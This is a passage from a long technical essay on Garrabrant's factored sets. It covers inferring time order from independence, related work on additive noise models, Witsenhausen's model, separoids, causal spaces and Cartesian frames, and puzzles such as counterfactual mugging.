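Graph methods do worse here. With only the three bits, they find that X and Z are independent given Y, which fits two chains and a fork, so they can't determine the direction of either arrow. The result is worse still when V is added. Because X and V together determine Y, Y and Z are independent given X and V, so the PC algorithm deletes the link between Y and Z. It also deletes the links from Z to X and V, since both are independent of Z given Y. This leaves Z connected to nothing, as in the earlier example of a list, its average and a noisy reading.

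Garrabrant acknowledged in the talk that graph methods sometimes have the advantage. In the example of rain, a broken pipe and a wet pavement, a graph method that assumes no hidden common causes can infer that rain influences the pavement. A factored set model may contain hidden factors. Rain and the pavement could share one factor while rain has another of its own, and then neither would be before the other.

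### Older tests for the same pattern

The test in the two-bit example was not new. Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf (2009), in *Causal Inference on Discrete Data using Additive Noise Models*, studied models of the form

Y = f(X) + N,

where the noise N is independent of X. They allowed for values arranged in a circle, so that addition wraps around. With two values, this is addition modulo 2, in which 1 + 1 = 0. If f leaves X unchanged, N is 1 exactly when the bits differ, so N is V. If f swaps 0 and 1, N is the opposite of V, which is independent of X in the same cases. The existence of a model with either function is therefore equivalent to the independence of X and V.

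They infer that X causes Y if such a model exists from X to Y but not from Y to X, and they justify this rule by Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations. The table for the noisy line allows a model from the sent bit to the received bit. The reverse model would require errors to be independent of the received bit, which they are not, so the rule gives the same direction as the factored set argument, which came 12 years later. The paper also includes experimental results and an algorithm for finite data.

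Lee and Spekkens (2015), in *Causal inference via algebraic geometry*, classified causal models of two binary variables by the equations and inequalities that their probabilities satisfy. In one class, one variable, B, influences the other, A, and A is B plus independent noise modulo 2. The test for this class is p₀₀ · p₀₁ = p₁₁ · p₁₀, where the first subscript is the value of A and the second is the value of B. In the noisy-line example, B is the sent bit and A is the received bit, and the equation holds because 0.56 · 0.06 = 0.24 · 0.14 = 0.0336.

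Their classification also includes cases that Garrabrant's two examples do not cover. In one, A is 1 only if both B and the noise are 1, so the outcome A = 1, B = 0 never occurs. That leaves three outcomes, but two non-constant variables need at least four to be independent. We could therefore infer nothing about the order from an orthogonality database. The missing outcome does not determine the direction by itself either, because it would also be missing if A influenced B and B was 1 whenever A or the noise was 1.

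Lee and Spekkens's classification is the earlier work that Garrabrant and colleagues describe as limited to two binary variables, but other researchers had already extended the same kind of noise to more variables. *Discovering causal structures in binary exclusive-or skew acyclic models* (2012) gives an algorithm for any number of binary variables, each of which is a function of earlier variables plus independent noise modulo 2. It finds the last variable in the causal order, removes it and repeats. The algorithm needs many more observations than there are combinations of values, so it is practical only for a moderate number of variables.

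*Identifiability of an Integer Modular Acyclic Additive Noise Model* (2014) extends the approach to variables with more than two values, again using addition that wraps around. It finds that the causal direction can be identified except in rare situations, and applies a multivariable algorithm to data on human body movements.

The factored set argument is more general than additive noise methods, which assume a particular form of model and test which direction it fits. Garrabrant's proof covers every factored set model that agrees with the database, including models with many hidden factors and no additive noise. His definitions also apply to any function of the variables and to conditional independence, as in the three-bit example. However, the older work provides procedures that people can run on a dataset.

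Mayer generalizes the two-bit proof from addition modulo 2 to any group, meaning any set with an operation that can be undone, as subtraction undoes addition. The real numbers under addition are one example. If X is structurally independent of the result of combining X with Y, then X is before Y. Mayer calls this a toy setting and leaves causal discovery in general to future work.

### When an independence is a coincidence

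All these conclusions depend on reading independence as orthogonality. Another reader of the online explanation wrote a program that reproduced the probabilities in its example by choosing Y first and then choosing X based on Y. A program can do the same for the noisy line by setting Y to 1 with probability 0.38, and then setting X to 1 with probability 12/19 if Y is 1 and 3/31 if Y is 0. This gives exactly the table above, although Y came first.

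The usual reply is that these numbers are finely tuned. If Y were 1 with probability 0.5 instead of 0.38 and the other two numbers stayed the same, errors would occur in 29% of the cases where X is 0 and 13% of those where X is 1, so X and V would no longer be independent. By contrast, if X comes first and has an independent chance of being flipped, X and V are independent whatever the probabilities.

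This reply assumes faithfulness for every variable definable on the outcomes, not just for X and Y. Some readers doubted that this was reasonable for a variable like V, which we construct from X and Y. One reader also pointed out that any exact independence is a coincidence if we consider all possible distributions. Even the graph X → Y does not guarantee that X and V are independent, since the error rate could differ between 0s and 1s. The independence supports "X before Y" only if we think a single source of errors that affects 0s and 1s equally is more plausible than two error rates that happen to match.

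Most tables of two binary variables contain no such independence. In the earlier patient example, 1/4 of the less ill patients die and 1/3 of the critically ill survive. These rates differ, so whether illness and death match is not independent of illness. It isn't independent of death either. The method therefore can't determine that the illness came before the death.

It is possible to list every case for four outcomes that all have positive probability. Two non-constant variables can be independent only if each value of one occurs with each value of the other, so both must divide the outcomes into two pairs. Only X, Y and V do this. After conditioning on any non-constant variable, at most three outcomes remain, so two variables are then independent only if one of them has become constant. The result therefore depends on which of the three pairs are independent:

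| Independent pairs | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| None | X or Y could be first |
| X and V only | X is before Y |
| Y and V only | Y is before X |
| X and Y only | X and Y are orthogonal, and both are before V |
| Two or three pairs | No factored set model fits |

The last row applies if errors on the noisy line have probability 0.5. The received bit is then a fair coin flip whatever the sender transmits, so X is independent of both Y and V. If both independences were orthogonalities, h(X) would share no factor with h(Y) or h(V). But Y and V together determine X, so h(X) would have to be empty, which is impossible because X is not constant. Some factored sets can produce these probabilities, such as the one with X and V as factors, but in none of them are both independences orthogonalities.

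A similar problem arises if the sender transmits 0s and 1s equally often and errors have probability 0.2. Errors are then independent of the received bit as well as the sent bit, so the argument would put each bit strictly before the other. Additive noise models also fail to identify a direction in these cases. *Causal Discovery in a Binary Exclusive-or Skew Acyclic Model* (2014) therefore assumes that noise never has probability 0.5, and calls this assumption essential. The model treats a variable with no causes as pure noise, so the assumption excludes both failures.

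A probability can be exactly 1/2 by definition rather than by coincidence. For example, let X be whether a person is taller than the median and Y whether they are older than the median. Both have probability 1/2, so each is independent of whether X and Y match, however height and age are related. A commenter on the talk used this example to ask which real situations the method was meant for.

When all four outcomes are equally likely, all three pairs are independent, so the three factorizations with two factors explain the data equally well. In the AXRP interview, Garrabrant said that neither his framework nor Pearl's handles probabilities like 1/2 well, although a reasoner with no information might assign them by treating all possibilities alike. He suggested adding a group of symmetries to the factored set, such as one that swaps two factors. Independences that come from the symmetry would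 then no longer count as coincidences. He didn't expect the fundamental theorem to carry over unchanged, and was unsure how inference would work.

The problem is worse for some continuous variables. Suppose X and N are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1, and Y = X + N. X is independent of Y − X, which suggests that X is before Y. But Y is also independent of X − Y/2, so by the same argument Y would be before X. This second independence holds because X − Y/2 equals (X − N)/2, which is uncorrelated with X + N, and uncorrelated jointly normal variables are independent. Related methods for linear models avoid this problem by assuming that the noise is not normal.

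Considering every variable makes faithfulness harder to satisfy than it is for graphs. If errors have probability 0.5, a graph of X and Y with no arrow fits perfectly, and faithfulness fails only when we include V. The number of possible coincidences also grows quickly. Three bits have eight outcomes, which we can divide into two groups in 127 ways, giving 8,001 pairs of yes/no variables to compare before any conditioning.

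Near-coincidences are a problem with limited data. If errors on the line had probability 0.48, for instance, a researcher would need about 6,000 transmissions for an 80% chance of detecting the dependence between X and Y at the usual 5% significance level. With fewer, the researcher would often conclude that they are independent. The inference also requires X and V to be exactly independent, which no amount of data can prove. Garrabrant told AXRP that the approach makes most sense for a trial that one can repeat very many times.

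### From proofs to a usable method

In the 2021 paper, Garrabrant did not know whether inferring time is decidable, meaning whether some procedure can always determine in finite time whether a database implies a given order. One could check larger and larger models for one that fits the database but violates the order, and stop on finding one. If the order holds in every model, this search would never end unless someone proved a limit on how large a model one needs to check.

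One could also search for proofs like those for two and three bits, which combine facts about which histories overlap and which are contained in others. In the AXRP interview, Garrabrant thought someone should be able to automate this search and produce good examples, even if the result wasn't a practical method. He left open whether the search could be efficient.

The 2024 paper and Mayer's 2025 paper develop the theory of structural independence but don't provide a discovery algorithm. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have settled whether the problem is decidable, or published a general algorithm, a test for finite samples or an application to real data. Mayer is confident that the theorem will lead to better causal discovery methods. The evidence that factored sets can be used to infer time order consists of small examples worked out by hand.

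Garrabrant proposed two extensions that could make the method more widely applicable. One is to infer time directly from probabilities, without looking for independences. A model with three two-valued factors has three adjustable probabilities, while a distribution over five outcomes has four, so the model can produce only some of the possible distributions. Data could therefore support or undermine the model even if no two variables are independent. Lee and Spekkens's tests for two binary variables use constraints of this kind.

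The other extension lets f leave some elements of S without an outcome, so the observer never sees them. This would represent selection in how the data were collected, as when a study includes only hospital patients.

Readers of the talk also debated whether to abandon graphs. One suggested presenting the framework as a bipartite graph, in which arrows run only from one group of nodes to another. The arrows would naturally run from the hidden factors to the variables that depend on them. Garrabrant replied that this seems natural only in comparison with Pearl. He might start that way for researchers who infer causal structure from data, but would eventually discard the graphs. He thought the disagreement might come from his greater interest in uses other than statistical inference.

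He objects to graphs partly because there are too many variables to draw a node for each. He explained on AXRP that a graph with ten two-valued nodes describes 1,024 possible worlds, and each way of partitioning those worlds is a variable. But a researcher usually cares about only a handful of variables, and a bipartite graph would show their histories clearly. Another reader had thought about factored sets for a year or two but reported still returning to Pearl's diagrams, without quite knowing why.

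## Earlier mathematics close to factored sets

Several theories besides Pearl's graphs use products, partitions or rules of independence in ways that resemble factored sets. The 2021 and 2024 papers on factored sets cite Pearl's structural causal models, but none of the related work from control theory, statistics and algebra, nor the recent theory of causal spaces.

### Background variables and response functions

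Factors play the role of the background variables in a structural causal model, and Garrabrant and colleagues use that name for the coordinates of a factored space. A variable's history consists of the background variables that can affect it, and may omit some that are its ancestors in the graph. Suppose X is a sent bit, Y is the received bit, and V is whether an error occurs. A checker compares the two bits and outputs Z, which is 1 if they differ. The graph has arrows from X to Y and from both bits to Z, so X is an ancestor of Z. But Z always equals V, so its history is {V}, and X is not before Z.

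Unconditional histories are an old idea. Mathematicians call an argument of a function essential if changing it alone can change the function's value, and on a finite product a function's history is its set of essential arguments. Conditional histories have no such direct counterpart in structural causal models, which instead use d-separation to identify conditional independences among the variables in the graph.

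The factors that Garrabrant and colleagues construct from a graph resemble the response functions that Alexander Balke and Judea Pearl introduced in 1994. A response function specifies the value a variable would take for each combination of its parents' values. The earlier example of critical illness and death has four possible response functions. The table shows two ways to assign them probabilities.

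| Response | Independent factors | Another assignment |
|---|---|---|
| Survives either way | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Dies only if critically ill | 1/2 | 5/12 |
| Dies only if not critically ill | 1/12 | 0 |
| Dies either way | 1/6 | 1/4 |

In both columns, 2/3 of the critically ill and 1/4 of the other patients die. Balke and Pearl treat the response as a single background variable that can have any distribution, so they allow both columns. Garrabrant and colleagues use one factor for each parent value and make the factors independent, so they allow only the first column.

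The difference matters for questions about what would have happened. The probability that a critically ill patient who died would have survived without the critical illness is 3/4 with independent factors and 5/8 with the other assignment. The observed death rates are compatible with any value from 5/8 to 1, and Balke and Pearl developed a method for calculating such bounds. The value 3/4 comes only from how the construction divides up the randomness. Garrabrant and colleagues designed the construction to reproduce the graph's independences, so there is no reason to trust the 3/4 here.

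Both versions allow the same distributions of illness and death, so the choice doesn't affect which functions of these variables are orthogonal, but it does affect their order in time. With two factors for death, "critically ill and dies" depends on only one of them, so it is strictly before death. With a single response variable, "critically ill and dies" has the same history as death.

### Witsenhausen's model

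In the 1970s, control theorist Hans Witsenhausen developed a model of decisions by several agents with different information. Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier turned it into a theory of causation in *Causal Inference Theory with Information Dependency Models*. Their paper is dated August 2021, between Garrabrant's talk on factored sets and his full paper on them.

Witsenhausen's model has a finite set of agents, a set of possible decisions for each agent, and a set of states of Nature. A configuration specifies the state of Nature and every agent's decision. Each agent has an information field, the collection of events whose occurrence the agent can determine when deciding. An agent's policy assigns a decision to each configuration using only this information. The model is solvable if, for every choice of policies, each state of Nature leads to exactly one combination of decisions.

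An "agent" can be an ordinary variable, such as the state of the pavement, whose decision is its value. Heymann and colleagues represent a structural causal model by giving Nature one independent coordinate per variable, and these coordinates correspond to factors. On a finite set, an information field is equivalent to a partition, whose parts are the smallest non-empty events in the field.

An agent's predecessors are the smallest set of agents whose decisions, together with the state of Nature, determine everything in that agent's information field. This definition resembles that of a history but includes only direct influences. In the graph rain → pavement → slip, the only predecessor of slipping is the pavement. Starting with slipping and repeatedly adding predecessors gives slipping, the pavement and rain, which matches the history of slipping.

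Heymann and colleagues use predecessors to define **topological separation**. To test whether B and C are separated given a set of variables W, one splits W into two groups and adds one group to B and the other to C. One then enlarges both sets by repeatedly adding predecessors that are not in W. B and C are separated if, for some split of W, the two enlarged sets do not overlap.

For example, rain and slipping are separated given the pavement. If the pavement is grouped with rain in one enlarged set, the other contains only slipping, because the pavement is in W. The conditional histories divide in the same way, with the factors for rain and the pavement in one and a factor for slipping in the other.

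*Topological Conditional Separation* (De Lara, Chancelier and Heymann, 2021) proves that this test is equivalent to d-separation, extended to graphs that may be infinite or contain cycles. One can therefore check for separation by comparing two sets instead of examining every path.

### A system with a cycle

Heymann and colleagues adapt an example from Witsenhausen in which three bits influence each other in a circle:

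- X₀ = (X₁ and not X₂) ⊕ N₀ ⊕ X₃
- X₁ = (X₂ and not X₀) ⊕ N₁ ⊕ X₄
- X₂ = (X₀ and not X₁) ⊕ N₂

Here ⊕ means XOR, and X₃, X₄ and the three N's are independent bits. For each combination of these five bits, the equations have exactly one solution.

X₃ and X₄ are separated given X₀, X₁ and X₂. If X₀ is grouped with X₃, and X₁ and X₂ with X₄, neither set gains any predecessors, because every remaining predecessor is already in the same set or in W. Given only X₀ and X₁, X₃ and X₄ can be dependent. For example, if each independent bit is 1 with probability 0.1, and we know that X₀ = 0 and X₁ = 1, the probability that X₄ = 1 is 0.1 if X₃ = 0 and 0.474 if X₃ = 1. Once we also know X₂, this probability no longer depends on X₃. According to Heymann and colleagues, σ-separation, an earlier criterion for cyclic graphs, does not detect this independence.

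Factored sets show that X₃ and X₄ are independent given X₀, X₁ and X₂. The factors are the five independent bits N₀, N₁, N₂, X₃ and X₄. Once we know X₀, X₁ and X₂, we can work out N₀ ⊕ X₃, N₁ ⊕ X₄ and N₂ from the equations, but nothing else. The conditional history of X₃ is therefore {N₀, X₃} and that of X₄ is {N₁, X₄}. These histories are disjoint, so X₃ and X₄ are conditionally orthogonal. The cycle causes no difficulty because we can solve the equations to write every variable as a function of the factors.

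Witsenhausen also allowed the order of decisions to vary. Suppose a coin toss decides whether Ann or Ben chooses first, and whoever goes second sees the other's choice. In a factored set, both choices depend on the coin and on both people's randomness, so each is before the other. Garrabrant suggested defining time conditionally, by comparing histories given an event. Given that Ann goes first, her choice is strictly before Ben's, and given that Ben goes first, the order reverses. Garrabrant was unsure whether conditional time has any philosophical importance.

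### Whether topological separation covers arbitrary functions

An information field can express a variable's dependence on any function of the other variables. For example, a variable could depend on a list of numbers only through their average. This is more precise than an arrow in a graph, which shows only that there is some influence.

But separation compares only listed agents, so to ask about a function one must add it as an agent. This brings back the problem with a list, its average and a noisy reading of the average. The list determines the average, so the average and the reading are independent given the list. Yet they are not separated given the list, because the average is a predecessor of the reading. The test agrees with d-separation on graphs, which also misses this independence.

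Heymann and colleagues also define predecessors within a context, meaning a restricted set of configurations. This definition lets them represent an influence that exists only in some circumstances. They also use a variable for whether an intervention takes place, which lets them combine Pearl's three rules for calculating the effects of interventions into one.

In some contexts, however, an agent has no smallest set of predecessors. Suppose a sensor copies a coin, a display copies the sensor, and the context is that the coin and the sensor agree. Either the coin or the sensor alone is enough to predict the display. The definition takes the intersection of all sufficient sets, which is empty here, so the coin and the display count as separated even though they always match.

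The theorem that separation implies independence thus needs a restriction on contexts. Garrabrant's mixing condition for conditional histories addresses the same problem. Contexts that only fix the value of one variable, such as whether someone intervenes, do not cause this problem.

Heymann and colleagues prove their theorem only for variables with countably many values, and give a continuous example in which its conclusion fails. Let X, Y and two noise terms be independent normal variables, and let Z = W·Y + noise and W = Z·X + noise. X and Y are then dependent given Z and W, because the joint density contains the term |1 − XY|, which measures how much the equations stretch or compress small regions. In a solvable countable version, X and Y would be independent given Z and W.

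### Separoids

In 2001, statistician Philip Dawid proposed a common set of rules for different notions of irrelevance. A **separoid** is a collection of elements with an order ≤, a way of combining any two elements, written ∨, and a relation x ⊥ y | z that obeys five rules:

1. x ⊥ y | x.
2. If x ⊥ y | z, then y ⊥ x | z.
3. If x ⊥ y | z and w ≤ y, then x ⊥ w | z.
4. If x ⊥ y | z and w ≤ y, then x ⊥ y | (z ∨ w).
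5. If x ⊥ y | z and x ⊥ w | (y ∨ z), then x ⊥ (y ∨ w) | z.

The elements can be the partitions of a set, where w ≤ y means that w is coarser than y, and ∨ means common refinement. Conditional orthogonality obeys all five rules, so it makes the partitions of a factored set into a separoid. Rule 1 holds because the history of x given x is empty. The other four correspond to symmetry, decomposition, weak union and contraction in the earlier comparison of orthogonality with d-separation.

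Since w ≤ y says that w is a function of y, separoids allow for variables that determine one another. They also offer a better version of the intersection rule, which makes d-separation unsuitable for such variables. Dawid calls a separoid strong if it obeys a sixth rule:

- If z ≤ y, w ≤ y, x ⊥ y | z and x ⊥ y | w, then x ⊥ y | (z ∧ w).

Here z ∧ w is the finest partition that is coarser than both z and w, so it contains the information they have in common. Orthogonality obeys this rule because conditional independence obeys it in any distribution that gives every element positive probability. If x is independent of y given z, then y affects the probability of x only through z. If the same is true of w, the probability of x can depend only on what z and w have in common. This holds in every such distribution that makes the factors independent, so the fundamental theorem implies that x and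 y are orthogonal given z ∧ w.

Let x be the noisy reading, let y and w both be the list, and let z be the average. The reading is orthogonal to the list given the average, and it is trivially orthogonal to the list given the list itself. The list and the average have the average in common, so the sixth rule implies only that the reading is orthogonal to the list given the average, which is true. The original intersection rule would wrongly imply that the reading is independent of the list when nothing is known.

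A separoid has no factors, and its rules do not determine which variables are irrelevant to which. Ordinary independence in a single distribution also obeys the first five rules. Orthogonality also obeys composition, which Dawid's rules do not require. Garrabrant defines "before" in terms of orthogonality, and composition guarantees that if two variables are both before a third, so is their combination.

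### Variation independence

Statisticians also have a notion of independence that doesn't use probabilities. Two variables are **variation independent** if every possible value of one can occur with every possible value of the other. They are variation independent given a third variable if this holds whenever the third variable is fixed at one of its values.

The factors in a factorization are by definition variation independent, and their values together identify a single element. The mixing condition requires the factors in a conditional history to be variation independent of the remaining factors within the given event.

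Orthogonal variables are always variation independent, but the converse is false. In the two-bit example, suppose the factors are the first bit and whether the bits differ. Every combination of the first and second bits occurs, so the bits are variation independent. They are not orthogonal, because both depend on the first bit.

Like ordinary independence, variation independence violates composition. Given two bits that can vary freely, the first is variation independent of the second and of whether the bits differ, but it is determined by the two together. Histories avoid this by recording where a variable's value comes from, in addition to which combinations of values are possible.

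### Decomposition operations

Universal algebra is the general study of sets with operations, such as addition and multiplication. A congruence is a partition of such a set in which the parts containing an operation's inputs determine the part containing its result. On a set with no operations, every partition is a congruence.

Two congruences θ and φ are a pair of **factor congruences** if, for any elements s and t, exactly one element is in the same part of θ as s and the same part of φ as t. On a set with no operations, this is Garrabrant's definition of a factorization with two factors, except that Garrabrant excludes trivial partitions. The function d that sends s and t to this element is a **decomposition operation**, and it is the same as the chimera function whose output agrees with s on θ and with t on φ.

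Algebraists also define decomposition operations by their laws:

- d(s, s) = s.
- d(d(s, t), r) = d(s, d(t, r)) = d(s, r).
- d commutes with the other operations, so applying d before or after them gives the same result.

The eleven identities for the chimera function in the 2021 paper correspond closely to older algebra. In this table, C(s, t) is short for χ_C(s, t), and C and D are sets of factors.

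| Chimera identities | Older counterpart |
|---|---|
| C(s, t) agrees with s on every factor in C | definition of d from θ |
| C(s, t) agrees with t on every other factor | definition of d from φ |
| C(s, s) = s | first law |
| C(C(s, t), r) = C(s, C(t, r)) = C(s, r) | second law |
| C(s, D(t, r)) = D(C(s, t), C(s, r)) | special case of the third law |
| C(D(s, t), r) = D(C(s, r), C(t, r)) | special case of the third law |
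| The complement of C sends (s, t) to C(t, s) | Boolean "not" |
| (C ∪ D)(s, t) = C(s, D(s, t)) | Boolean "or" |
| (C ∩ D)(s, t) = C(D(s, t), t) | Boolean "and" |
| The set of all factors sends (s, t) to s | Boolean "true" |
| The empty set sends (s, t) to t | Boolean "false" |

The special cases come from treating D as one of the other operations. The third law then says that

C(D(s, t), D(u, v)) = D(C(s, u), C(t, v)).

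If s = t, the left side becomes C(s, D(u, v)), because D(s, s) = s. This gives the first special case, and setting u = v gives the other.

The last five rows describe how the operations for different sets of factors fit together. In 1991, the algebraist George Bergman studied Boolean algebras that act on sets by essentially the same identities. In that setting, C(s, t) can be read as "if C, then s, otherwise t". The chimera function is therefore essentially older mathematics under a new name. Garrabrant did not present the identities as discoveries and called their proof trivial.

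Algebraists use a set's operations to choose between its factorizations, while Garrabrant uses facts about independence. The ring of integers modulo 6 splits into two factors in only one way, given by the remainders modulo 2 and modulo 3. Without addition and multiplication, the same six numbers have 60 factorizations into two factors.

The mixing condition also has an algebraic form. An event satisfies it for a set of factors H if the event is closed under the operation χ_H, meaning that combining any two of its elements with χ_H gives another element of the event. But the laws of decomposition operations contain no probabilities, so they do not describe which variables are independent.

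### Causal spaces

Park, Schölkopf and colleagues (2023), in *A Measure-Theoretic Axiomatisation of Causality*, also start from a product of sets but treat interventions as basic. A **causal space** consists of a product space, a probability distribution on it, and a causal kernel for every set S of coordinates. The kernel gives the distribution that results from setting the coordinates in S to chosen values. There are two axioms:

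- Intervening on no coordinates leaves the original distribution unchanged.
- After an intervention, the coordinates in S have the values that the intervention gave them.

In their example, the coordinates are the altitude and temperature of a random location. Altitude has mean 1,000 metres and variance 300, and temperature has mean 10°C and variance 1. Setting the altitude to *a* metres gives a temperature with mean (1200 − *a*)/20 and variance 1/4. Setting the temperature, for instance by heating the place, doesn't change the distribution of altitude.

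A factored space for this example could have altitude as one factor and all other influences on temperature as another. Temperature is then a function of both factors, so altitude is strictly before it. In the causal space, altitude and temperature are the coordinates, even though they are correlated. A causal space allows any distribution on the product, so its product structure alone doesn't guarantee any independence.

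Causal kernels also specify what an intervention leaves unchanged, which factored sets do not. Under the kernel for temperature, for example, altitude keeps its original distribution.

The two frameworks still share an important restriction on what one can cleanly change. Park and colleagues allow interventions only on whole coordinates. If someone forces a die to land on 6, the probability of a 5 becomes zero, but this is part of the intervention and not an effect of it. For a similar reason, Garrabrant calls a partition "counterfactable" only if it is the common refinement of the factors in its history. The second bit in the two-bit example is not counterfactable, because it depends on both factors without determining either.

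Park and colleagues discuss three earlier attempts to base causality on measure theory, the standard foundation of probability. Factored sets are not among them. Park and colleagues find one of the three, by Heymann and colleagues, highly relevant, but criticize it because it only handles countable outcomes and has difficulties with cycles.

### An exact test for arbitrary functions

None of these theories appears to contain an equivalent of the fundamental theorem of factored sets, which gives an exact test for independences among arbitrary functions of the factors. Topological separation is closest in form because it also depends on whether two sets overlap, but Heymann and colleagues prove only that it is sufficient for independence. On graphs, it is exact only in the same sense as d-separation, which applies to the listed variables and leaves the functions between them unspecified. Mayer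 draws the same contrast with D-separation.

One could already settle any particular finite case by checking whether the two sides of the independence equation are the same polynomial. The fundamental theorem shows that comparing histories always gives the same answer. The histories also show which factors are responsible when two variables are not orthogonal.

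## From Cartesian frames to factored sets

Garrabrant calls the connection between Cartesian frames and factored sets "rather strong". He gives an exact correspondence for a single Cartesian frame and for a frame with a multiplicative subagent, such as a member of a team.

### One table, two or three factors

The market stall's table illustrates both cases. Ann chooses the product, Ben chooses the place, and the entries are the day's takings.

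| | Cold | Hot |
|---|---|---|
| Tea, park | 4 | 1 |
| Tea, station | 6 | 3 |
| Ice cream, park | 0 | 9 |
| Ice cream, station | 2 | 5 |

To turn this frame into a factored set model, let S be the eight cells of the table. One factor divides the cells by row and the other by column. The function f sends each cell to its entry.

This model contains everything in the frame except which side is the agent. Transposing the table leaves the cells and the two factors unchanged, so the team's frame and its dual give the same model. Any model with two factors becomes a frame once someone decides which factor is the agent. Frames with only one row or column are a minor exception, because a factor must have at least two parts.

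A model with three factors (product, place and weather) represents both this table and Ann's, in which Ben's choice is part of the environment. Ann is the product factor, so merging place and weather gives her table. The team is the product and place factors together, so merging those two gives the team's table. There are six ways to assign some of the three factors to the agent and the rest to the environment. The model allows all six, including the one in which the weather alone is the agent.

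Commitments don't correspond to a grouping of factors. If Ann and Ben agree never to sell tea in the park, six cells remain. Ann's and Ben's choices are no longer orthogonal given this agreement, because selling tea now requires Ben to be at the station.

### Why Garrabrant moved on

Garrabrant thinks that factored sets capture a meaningful notion of time and that Cartesian frames mostly fail to. He said on AXRP that he finished the work on frames dissatisfied with their basic ingredient, the function that maps each pair of an option and an environment to a world. He thought this function should be derived from something simpler. A frame assumes that the agent's part and the environment's part can be changed separately, and asking what makes that possible led him to orthogonality.

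One limitation of frames is that they convert to only two factors, the agent and the environment. A variable's history can therefore contain neither factor, one of them, or both, so an order in time has at most three stages.

Suppose someone decides whether to carry an umbrella after seeing the morning weather. At noon, they decide where to eat based on the new weather and whether they got wet. In a model with two factors, the person's overall policy and the environment, both actions depend on both factors, so they have the same history. Now suppose the morning weather, morning policy, noon weather and noon policy are separate factors. The first action depends on the two morning factors and the second depends on all four, so the first is strictly before the second.

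### Observing an event

In a frame, an agent observes an event if it can make its choice conditional on that event in every possible way. The definition for factored sets is about what the agent can safely ignore. Let A be a partition whose parts are the agent's options, E an event, and W a partition that records everything the agent cares about. A **observes** E with respect to W if:

- A is orthogonal to whether E holds.
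- A is orthogonal to W given that E is false.

The first condition means that the agent's choice can't affect whether E happens. The second means that if E doesn't happen, the choice doesn't affect anything the agent cares about. The agent can then choose as if E were certain.

The incompatibility of control and observation was a theorem about frames and is now part of the definition. If one option guarantees an event and another prevents it, the event depends on the choice, so the first condition fails. In a model with two factors, the first condition means that each column lies wholly inside or outside the event, which is the lemma Garrabrant used to prove the theorem.

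An agent that can see the weather has to respond to both rain and dry weather, so Garrabrant also defines what it means for A to observe a partition. A must be orthogonal to the partition and split into one smaller choice for each part, where each smaller choice is irrelevant to W outside its own part. He describes these smaller choices as subagents, each observing a different part.

For the umbrella agent that can see the weather, the factors could be what to do in rain, what to do in dry weather, and the weather itself. Only the plan for the actual weather makes a difference, so the agent observes the weather.

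Converting the agent's four-row table directly into two factors doesn't give this result, because a single factor then covers all four policies. The plan for rain and the plan for dry weather both depend on this factor, so they are not orthogonal. There are three ways to factor the four policies into two factors, and only the one that separates the two plans works. The frame's notion of observation therefore carries over to factored sets only if we also find the right way to factor the agent.

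### Two puzzles about seeing and choosing

In Transparent Newcomb, one box contains $1,000, and a second, transparent box contains either $1 million or nothing. A perfect predictor put the million in the second box only if it predicted that you would take just that box on seeing it full.

This version, which *Transparent Newcomb's Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing* also uses, comes from Gary Drescher. If A is how you would respond to a full box, the box is full exactly when that response is to take one box. A is therefore not orthogonal to whether the box is full, and the first condition fails. Someone who would take both boxes on seeing the million never sees it, even though it is tempting to treat the million as settled once you see it. The second condition holds, because you can tell from an empty box how you would have responded to a full one.

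The exact wording of the prediction matters. Suppose the predictor instead tried to predict what you would actually do. If you would take one box on seeing the million and both boxes otherwise, either prediction would come true. If you would do the opposite, neither would come true. In both cases, your policy doesn't determine what happens, so neither a frame nor a factored set can represent the problem without a further rule.

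In counterfactual mugging, a trustworthy predictor tosses a fair coin and asks you for $100 if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails.

The puzzle comes from *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009). Its payoffs are:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | +$10,000 | −$100 |
| Refuse if asked | $0 | $0 |

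Suppose the coin lands tails. Your policy has no effect on the coin, so the first condition holds. But if the coin had landed heads, your policy would have determined whether you got $10,000, so the second condition fails and you can't safely ignore the heads column. Paying is worth an average of $4,950 over both columns, while refusing is worth nothing.

The older definition gives the same answers. In transparent Newcomb, the frame has one column, which contains both a world where the box is full and a world where it is empty. In counterfactual mugging, the agent could observe tails only if the frame had a row with $10,000 for heads and $0 for tails, and it has no such row.

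None of this proves that you should pay. W records what you care about, and someone who has seen tails might no longer care what would have happened on heads. W would then not distinguish between the heads worlds, so the second condition would hold and the person could refuse. Under this definition, the disagreement about paying becomes a disagreement about W. Nesov sharpens the disagreement by supposing the coin is deterministic, so that you would get the $10,000 in almost no part of reality.

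People usually ignore worlds that they know are not actual. Garrabrant suggests treating this as a simplifying assumption. An agent that sees a coin land heads might assume that its decision has no effect on the worlds where the coin landed tails, even if that is only approximately true.

### When a counterfactual is well defined

Garrabrant uses the chimera function to work out what would have happened if a variable X had been different. The function takes the values of the factors in X's history from an element in which X has the new value, and keeps the original values of the other factors.

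The result is unique if X is counterfactable, meaning that X determines every factor in its history. In the stall example, the combination of product and place is counterfactable. Many variables are not, but they may meet a weaker condition. X is **counterfactable relative to W** if the factors in its history are orthogonal to W given X. There may then be several ways to give X its new value, but their differences don't affect W.

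The average of two coin flips passes this test if W is a noisy reading of the average. Suppose both coins landed tails and the instrument's error is +0.1, so the reading is 0.1. If the average had been ½, the reading would have been 0.6, whichever coin had landed heads.

The restaurant bill fails the test if W is the waiter's mood. Suppose the price is $40 and the tip is $10. If the total had been $60 instead of $50, would the waiter have been happier? The question has no definite answer because "the total was $60" doesn't specify whether the extra $10 went to the price or the tip, and only the tip affects the waiter's mood.

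Garrabrant proposes replacing the vague event with a more specific one, such as "the price was $40 and the tip was $20". He interprets two standard decision theories as rules for choosing this event. Evidential decision theory evaluates an act by what it would be evidence for, so it weights the possible combinations of price and tip by their probability given the total. Causal decision theory evaluates an act by its effects and needs a causal graph. In the earlier model of illness and death, it would replace "the patient dies" with "the patient would die whether or not critically ill", which makes death independent of its usual cause. Garrabrant rejects both as general answers, though they lead to the same choice if all the options are counterfactable and the agent chooses before making any observations.

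Full counterfactability is hard for real events to satisfy. The history of a snowstorm includes most of the region's weather over the preceding days, so a counterfactable version of "there was a snowstorm last night" would need to describe much of that weather. Conditioning on earlier facts or using a coarser W weakens the requirement.

### Subagents as variables that a team screens off

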